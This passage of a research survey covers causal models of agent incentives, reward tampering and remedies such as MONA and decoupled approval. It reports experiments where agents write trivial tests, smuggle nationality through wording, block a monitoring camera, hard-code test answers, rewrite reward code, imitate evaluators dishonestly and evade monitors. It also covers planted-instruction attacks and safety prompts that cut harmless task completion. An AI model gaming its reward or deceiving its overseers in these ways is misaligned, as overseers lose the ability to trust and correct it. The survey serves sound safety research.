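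They showed that several earlier remedies use the same method but choose different defaults. Current-reward-function optimisation and the recommender that maximises predicted clicks both hold the delicate variable at a fixed value. A counterfactual reward function uses a safe policy as the default, and decoupled approval draws a second action from the agent's own policy.

All of these remedies therefore assume that the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to damage it by accident. According to Farquhar and colleagues, earlier papers had not acknowledged this assumption. They compared such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling.

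Their second experiment shows what happens without stability. It uses an existing simulation in which 20 recommender systems choose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users who get good recommendations return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful systems replace the least successful ones, which favours systems that make their users more predictable.

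Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since a company may reasonably win customers with a good service. Over 100 runs, three versions of the method slowed the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. Preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. In this simulation, an accurate system changes people's preferences just by showing them more of what they already like.

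Stability is hard to prove. The method also requires designers to draw the causal graph, observe the delicate variable at least in part, and decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical question. Except for effects within one step, experiments cannot measure how much of an action's effect runs along a particular path, so the program has to calculate it in a simulator or rely on further assumptions.

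### Causes in games

The arrows in Koller and Milch's multi-agent diagrams represent statistical dependence, which is enough to find an equilibrium but not to predict the effect of intervening in a game. Hammond, Fox, Everitt, Carey and two Oxford colleagues combined game-theoretic and causal reasoning in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Their *structural causal games* extend the structural causal influence model of 2021 from one agent to several.

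In the store example, we can use such a model to work out what would happen if a law fixed the price at 5, and whether a customer who refused to pay 10 would have bought at 5. With the numbers above, only lukewarm customers refuse at 10, so the customer would have bought at 5.

An intervention may also lead the agents to change their policies. To track this, the paper introduces *mechanised games*, which add nodes for each agent's decision rule and for the probabilities that govern the other variables. Suppose the share of keen customers falls from 70 to 40 percent. Full price now earns the store at most 4 on average, so it always gives the discount. Each customer knows how keen they are, so the customer's rule stays the same. In the mechanised game, an arrow runs from the distribution of keenness to the store's rule but not to the customer's.

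### From incentives to agents

The Causal Incentives Working Group keeps a list of its papers, and the last ones on the incentive tests date from 2022. In one of them, Carolyn Ashurst, Carey, Silvia Chiappa and Everitt study when a prediction system has an incentive to be unfair, and conclude that this can happen even when the labels it learns from are completely fair. The papers from 2023 and 2024 are mostly about what an agent is, what it intends and what it knows.

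This change came partly from a gap in the theory of influence diagrams, which gave modellers no rule for when to draw the square that represents an agent's decision. *Discovering Agents* supplied a causal definition of agency that lets researchers test whether a system contains an agent. Other papers defined deception, intention and human control in causal terms. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

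*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) continued this line of work. Everitt and Richens are among its co-authors, so it is not evidence that other groups adopted the diagrams. The paper addresses how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly when the people asking cannot check the answer. It uses one influence diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct in the first diagram, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the second.

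In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. Suppose the engineer marks 1,000 answers without a mistake. A system that reports its own best judgement and a system that predicts what the engineer would say would both get full marks. If later code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first system reports the bug, while the second calls the code correct.

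Their main theorem generalises this. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and the training method has no preference among systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce the system that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn, such as an engineer regularly overlooking one kind of bug, imitation scores higher than honesty, and every sufficiently capable system imitates the evaluator.

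The argument resembles the mirror-image proof of 2017, in which two environments gave the same observed rewards but different true ones. Here, two systems score the same in training but have different aims. The theorem does not rule out methods that inspect a system's internals or otherwise favour honest systems, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability tools as a source of feedback. The proof takes its definitions from the diagrams but does not use the four incentive tests. It depends on which policies score best in training.

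### Language models that draw their own diagrams

Van Merwijk and colleagues listed one early outside use in recommender research, a 2021 workshop paper on user tampering by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Hahm, Jin and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST, in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), had language models draw influence diagrams of the tasks they performed as agents operating a phone or running code.

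Before starting a task, the model receives the user's instruction and a list of possible actions. It builds a diagram by calling functions based on PyCID that add nodes and arrows, and a program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. The program then converts the diagram to text and puts it at the start of the model's prompt, with an instruction to work out which part of the diagram the task has reached and how to act more safely and helpfully. After each action, the model may revise the diagram.

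In one test, a user asked the agent to share the latest text message, which contained a verification code. The agent's diagram included a utility node for violating privacy, and the agent asked for consent first. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt said that it should not share sensitive information, but then shared the message.

Hahm and colleagues used three sets of risky tasks. MobileSafetyBench has 35 tasks on an emulated phone, not counting its tests of planted instructions. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases of harmful code, and AgentHarm has 176 requests for things like ransomware. The table gives the share of each set that GPT-4o refused. Two of the figures for the ordinary safety prompt are calculated from the gains Hahm and colleagues reported.

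| Tasks | Safety prompt | Diagram, never revised | Diagram, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | 26% | 37% | 80% |
| RedCode-Exec | 31% | 46% | 47% |
| AgentHarm | 74% | 85% | 87% |

Revision made a large difference only in the phone tasks, where the danger often appears partway through, while in the code tasks it is usually visible from the start. In one phone task, the user tells the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the conversation turns out to be about planning a theft.

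The method also helped GPT-4o resist instructions that an attacker had planted in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted seven of ten such attacks, up from one, but Qwen2.5-72B stayed at three and Gemini-1.5-Pro rose only from none to one. Qwen and Gemini sometimes added the attacker's instruction to the diagram as a new node, so an easily misled model can draw a diagram that misleads it. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, and two of the models completed up to 14 percent fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission to read messages.

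Everitt and colleagues diagrammed the objective an agent had been trained on to work out what it would have an incentive to do. In Hahm and colleagues' diagrams, the utility nodes are goals the model writes for itself, such as finishing the task and avoiding harm, and its behaviour may not follow them. The program checks only the diagram's form, not whether its arrows are correct. The main comparisons are with other safety prompts, so some of the gain may come from making the model think longer about risks rather than from the diagram itself. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less or more.

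### Economists and runtime designers

Sebastian Benthall of the International Computer Science Institute and New York University and Alan Lujan of Johns Hopkins adapted the 2021 models for economics. Their 2026 paper, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, mainly adds limits on what an agent may choose and variables whose values the model leaves open. The limits can, for example, prevent a consumer from spending more than they have. The open variables let a modeller join two models by using the output of one to set the open variables in the other.

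Their simplest example is a person who divides money between two periods. Savings are the only link between the periods, so the modeller can solve the second period for each possible level of savings and then use the answers to solve the first. If each period has 1,000 possible policies and savings can take ten values, the modeller evaluates about 11,000 cases instead of a million.

The shortcut works if the linking variables are d-separated from the later utilities, given the later decisions and what the person observes when making them. If the person gets used to a comfortable life, high spending now makes the same spending less satisfying later. Past spending then affects the second period directly as well as through savings, so the modeller has to add it to the linking variables.

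Benthall and Lujan also define a version that repeats over time. It does not assume that agents form beliefs rationally, so a modeller can represent an agent with limited memory that must choose what to remember. They describe the group's work on reward tampering and recommenders as background, and implement their models in a separate library, scikit-agent. They use d-separation to break problems into parts and, at least in the core theory, do not analyse what an agent has an incentive to control. Their models so far have a single agent, and Benthall and Lujan hope to extend them to several.

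Some later work on incentives cites the criteria without using them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for long-lived personal assistants, calls the 2021 analysis descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph and derives what the agent has an incentive to do. The proposal instead installs incentives in a running assistant and measures whether its behaviour changes. On this view, an incentive, however well described, has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

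## 2021–2026: what became of the remedies for corrupted and tampered reward

Hahm and colleagues, and Benthall and Lujan, borrowed the influence diagrams but not the remedies for tampering. By 2021 the DeepMind researchers had proposed six: quantilisation, decoupled feedback, current-reward-function optimisation, uninfluenceable learning, belief-based reward and decoupled approval. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), listed the main strategies then used against reward hacking. Developers kept agents to well-understood environments or low-risk actions, and regularised training to limit how hard a system optimises. They gave supervisors tools for judging work that is hard to check, rewarded the steps of a task as well as its result, and changed the reward when they noticed bad behaviour. None of the six remedies is on the list. Rewarding the steps comes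 closest, because it expresses the supervisor's approval of them.

### Quantilisation and decoupled feedback

Everitt and colleagues had already called their quantilising agents extremely inefficient in 2017. Even the simple version has to visit every state before choosing one, which a language model could never do because there are too many possible texts.

The group's later theory also moved away from quantilisation. Influence diagrams help designers change what an agent can gain, whereas a quantiliser would still score more in a corrupt state and only searches less hard for the highest score. Everitt and colleagues' overview of incentives names several methods that remove instrumental control incentives, including decoupled approval, current-reward-function optimisation and path-specific objectives, but quantilisation does not remove them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mention quantilisation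 in one sentence, as a way to avoid optimising a reward too hard, and credit Taylor's original proposal.

The influence of decoupled feedback is easier to trace, because Uesato and colleagues built decoupled approval on it. They kept the principle that an agent should learn from feedback about something other than its current action, but dropped the majority vote and the questions about random states.

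### Remedies that need a model of the world

Current-reward-function optimisation and counterfactual reward functions both assume an agent that simulates the results of its plans and then scores them. Google DeepMind trained the language models in the MONA experiments with policy gradients, which adjust the network according to rewards it has already received. Such an agent never scores simulated results, so there is no step at which to substitute the current reward function.

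Counterfactual rewards also need a causal model, to predict what the user would have said under another policy. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, describe the same difficulty for *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for changing something, such as a user's preferences, relative to a safe baseline. Micah Carroll and his colleagues had inferred such a model from a user's interactions with a recommender system, but only in a toy environment. Path-specific objectives need one too, and Ward and colleagues wanted to see them extended to several time steps and tested in less toy-like settings.

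An impact measure makes the agent try not to influence the user, so the agent may gain by keeping the user from developing new interests, whereas a path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to try to influence the user.

Belief-based reward was still untested in 2021. In the most similar later method, a person uses interpretability tools to inspect a network's internal workings and bases feedback on what they find, such as a plan to deceive. Ward and colleagues conclude from a diagram that the agent would gain by fooling the tools. Their reasoning also reveals a problem for belief-based reward in large networks. Gradient descent on the feedback changes the network's weights, and so its activations, which means the reward function would be reading internals that its own output alters. Belief-based reward was safer in theory because it assumed a separate model that learned only to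 predict.

Ward and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about *scalable oversight*, in which a helper system points out faults in an agent's work to the person judging it. The agent's behaviour still affects its feedback through the person's judgement, so the agent can gain by manipulating the person or deceiving the helper, and the two systems might collude. Scalable oversight may make manipulation harder, but it leaves in place the incentive that the earlier remedies were meant to remove.

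### MONA

Of the six remedies, decoupled approval has the closest descendant, MONA (*myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*). Both combine an agent that ignores the future with a supervisor who thinks ahead. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, had reviewed decoupled approval in 2020, and the MONA team thanked Everitt, Uesato and Ngo for their advice.

MONA addresses *multi-step* reward hacking, where the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. It does not prevent single-step hacking, such as a chatbot flattering its user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacking much harder to detect, since early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

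An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

A MONA agent chooses the action with the highest value of

reward now + approval

Approval is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The supervisor may predict the action's results but must make the estimate before seeing them.

Farquhar and colleagues used the 2021 test for instrumental control incentives to compare an ordinary agent with a MONA agent. The ordinary agent has such an incentive on the states and rewards of the present step and every later one, while the MONA agent has it only on the present state, reward and approval. This is because no path leads from later states to what the MONA agent maximises.

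They tested the method in three environments:

| Environment | Task | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a programming problem, then write code that the tests will score | Write correct but trivial tests that poor code can pass |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text alone | Hide the nationality in the wording |
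| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole on a grid, while a camera watches and ends the episode | Block the camera and push in two boxes |

In each environment, one agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning and another by MONA. Both learned from the same feedback, and the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

For the programming problems, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained ten times with each method. It earned up to 1 for writing valid, correct tests and up to 1 for code that passed them, but nothing for how well the tests covered the problem. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on the separate tests. It also tried same-answer tests during training, but they earned no more than thorough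 tests at the step where it wrote them, so training did not reinforce them.

The researchers built the loan data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, and the sign of their cash flow 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. Both kinds of agent learned to avoid the penalty almost completely, but the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. In one example, it rewrote the applications of a Welsh and an English woman who each earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. It described the Welsh woman's debts as very low for her income but warned that the English woman had very little left over, and the next step used the difference in tone as a signal of nationality.

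The researchers changed only the nationality in the applications to check that it caused the decisions. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

On the grid, the agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. Suppose pushing in one box takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera to push in both takes 30. Then the honest plan would earn 0.90 and the hack 1.70. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned the hack, but the MONA agent did not. Adding noise to the approval made the MONA agent less reliable at the task. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was a somewhat longer horizon at which an agent did well without hacking.

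### How MONA compares with decoupled approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a form of approval that they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen model decided each loan from the agent's rewritten text, and the resulting score served as approval of the text. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later self, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen model, again by conveying nationality through tone. The failure came from basing approval on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues' supervisor judges an action without seeing its results, so the experiment is not direct evidence against their method.

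Consulting more judges may not help either. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a supervisor who asks a prediction market how well a rewritten application will turn out. The traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, so the supervisor approves the hack without understanding it. The 2017 majority vote has the same weakness.

The two methods protect against different things:

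| | Decoupled approval (2020) | MONA (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Action that the feedback is about | One drawn separately from the action taken | The action taken |
| Reward from the environment | Not used | Used for the present step |
| Incentive to prepare tampering for later steps | Removed | Removed |
| Incentive to tamper with the present step's feedback | Removed, if tampering shifts every answer equally | Remains |
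| Tests | Blocks in a simulated 3D room | Language models over two steps, and a grid |

Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as resting on stronger assumptions than MONA, but those assumptions provide protection that MONA lacks. In REALab, myopic agents that, like MONA's, requested feedback on the action they had just taken still tampered when a register was within reach. Decoupling prevented more than half of this tampering.

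MONA also cannot stop an agent from writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, since this hack takes only one step. Designers have to make the steps small enough for a supervisor to judge each one. Shah's 2020 objection that a first attempt may do permanent damage seems to apply here too, since the MONA agents tried the hacks before learning to avoid them.

MONA can also make an agent less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no supervisor would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures do limited harm, and advise closer monitoring first.

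They warn, however, against using the monitor as a training signal for ordinary reinforcement learning, because this may teach the agent to evade it. They compare this to weak antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria. The REALab agent that learned to get past its tampering detector is an earlier example of such evasion.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks it?

The incentive analysis describes an agent that does whatever earns the most reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. Turner, who had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, admitted that he used to believe it did.

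Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. On his account, reward changes the agent by strengthening the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens its routines for finding and binning rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's habit of pressing it, but its training has given it no reason to want that.

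He accepts that some algorithms provably do produce agents that aim for reward. *Value iteration*, for example, estimates each state's value and repeatedly passes the value of good states back to the states that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would eventually go there. But such guarantees depend on thorough exploration, and a machine that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

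Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that goes with high reward. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that seek red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things.

In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE. The essay therefore does not cover agents that predict rewards and plan to maximise them, the kind of agent that current-reward-function optimisation was meant to fix.

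Everitt and his co-authors had made a weaker claim than the one Turner's title denies. Their 2021 definition of a response incentive concerns what affects an *optimal* decision. In a later overview, they list incentives among the forces that shape behaviour, along with computational limits, the learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment. Uesato and colleagues had argued in 2020 that incentives matter even if current systems do not tamper, because the same incentives may lead more capable systems to tamper.

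How good that reply is depends on what becomes more capable. If the training process gets better at searching for high-scoring policies, agents should move towards the ones the diagrams describe. Something like this happened with the loan agents, which first learned a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, then found a better one that needed more. But if the trained agent itself becomes better at planning, it will get better at pursuing whatever aims it has acquired, which may not include reward.

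A mistake in the loan experiment supports Turner's view that an agent's earlier habits matter. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning nationality openly and hid it in the wording instead. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject and that this shaped what it tried during training.

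The REALab results count against a broad reading of Turner's claim, because the standard agent there learned by trial and error to tamper with the blocks that stored its reward. Turner's essay allows for this. When asked what would happen if a robot pressed its reward button early in training, he replied that designers should keep the button away until the robot can model the effects of pressing it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether agents will come across tampering while still learning.

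Turner's argument also leaves a motive for tampering. He expects a robot that cares about clearing rubbish to refuse to press the button, because pressing it would stop the robot from clearing rubbish in future. A change-considering agent protects its current reward function for the same reason. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button to stop others from changing its values. Pope and Turner classify this as seeking power instead of reward, but it would still be reward tampering under the 2021 definition.

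The objection also limits what the remedies can guarantee. MONA removes the training incentive for an agent to hack its reward over several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still do so because of a character it acquired in some other way.

### The evidence from language models

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic brought the term *reward tampering* into research on language models. They trained a model on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to game its reward, then gave it the chance to rewrite the code that calculated the reward. It did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Like Everitt and colleagues, they reserved the term for interference with the reward mechanism itself. Farquhar and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, but one of their environments shows that it can be hard to separate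 from other reward hacking, because an agent that writes easy tests for itself is influencing the process that produces its reward, yet the designers asked it to write the tests.

In most of the cases that developers and users reported in 2025, models exploited a scorer without altering it, for example by hard-coding the answers that a program's tests expected. A reviewer of Turner's essay cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour on such tests as a real example of reward-seeking. Turner replied to such arguments in December 2025 that the same behaviour can come from different motives, and that a model that writes about getting reward may only mean doing well. But he thought reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. A language model has already read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen its existing thoughts about reward. In the experiments where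 language models did interfere with their own reward, the researchers had arranged the opportunity, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.
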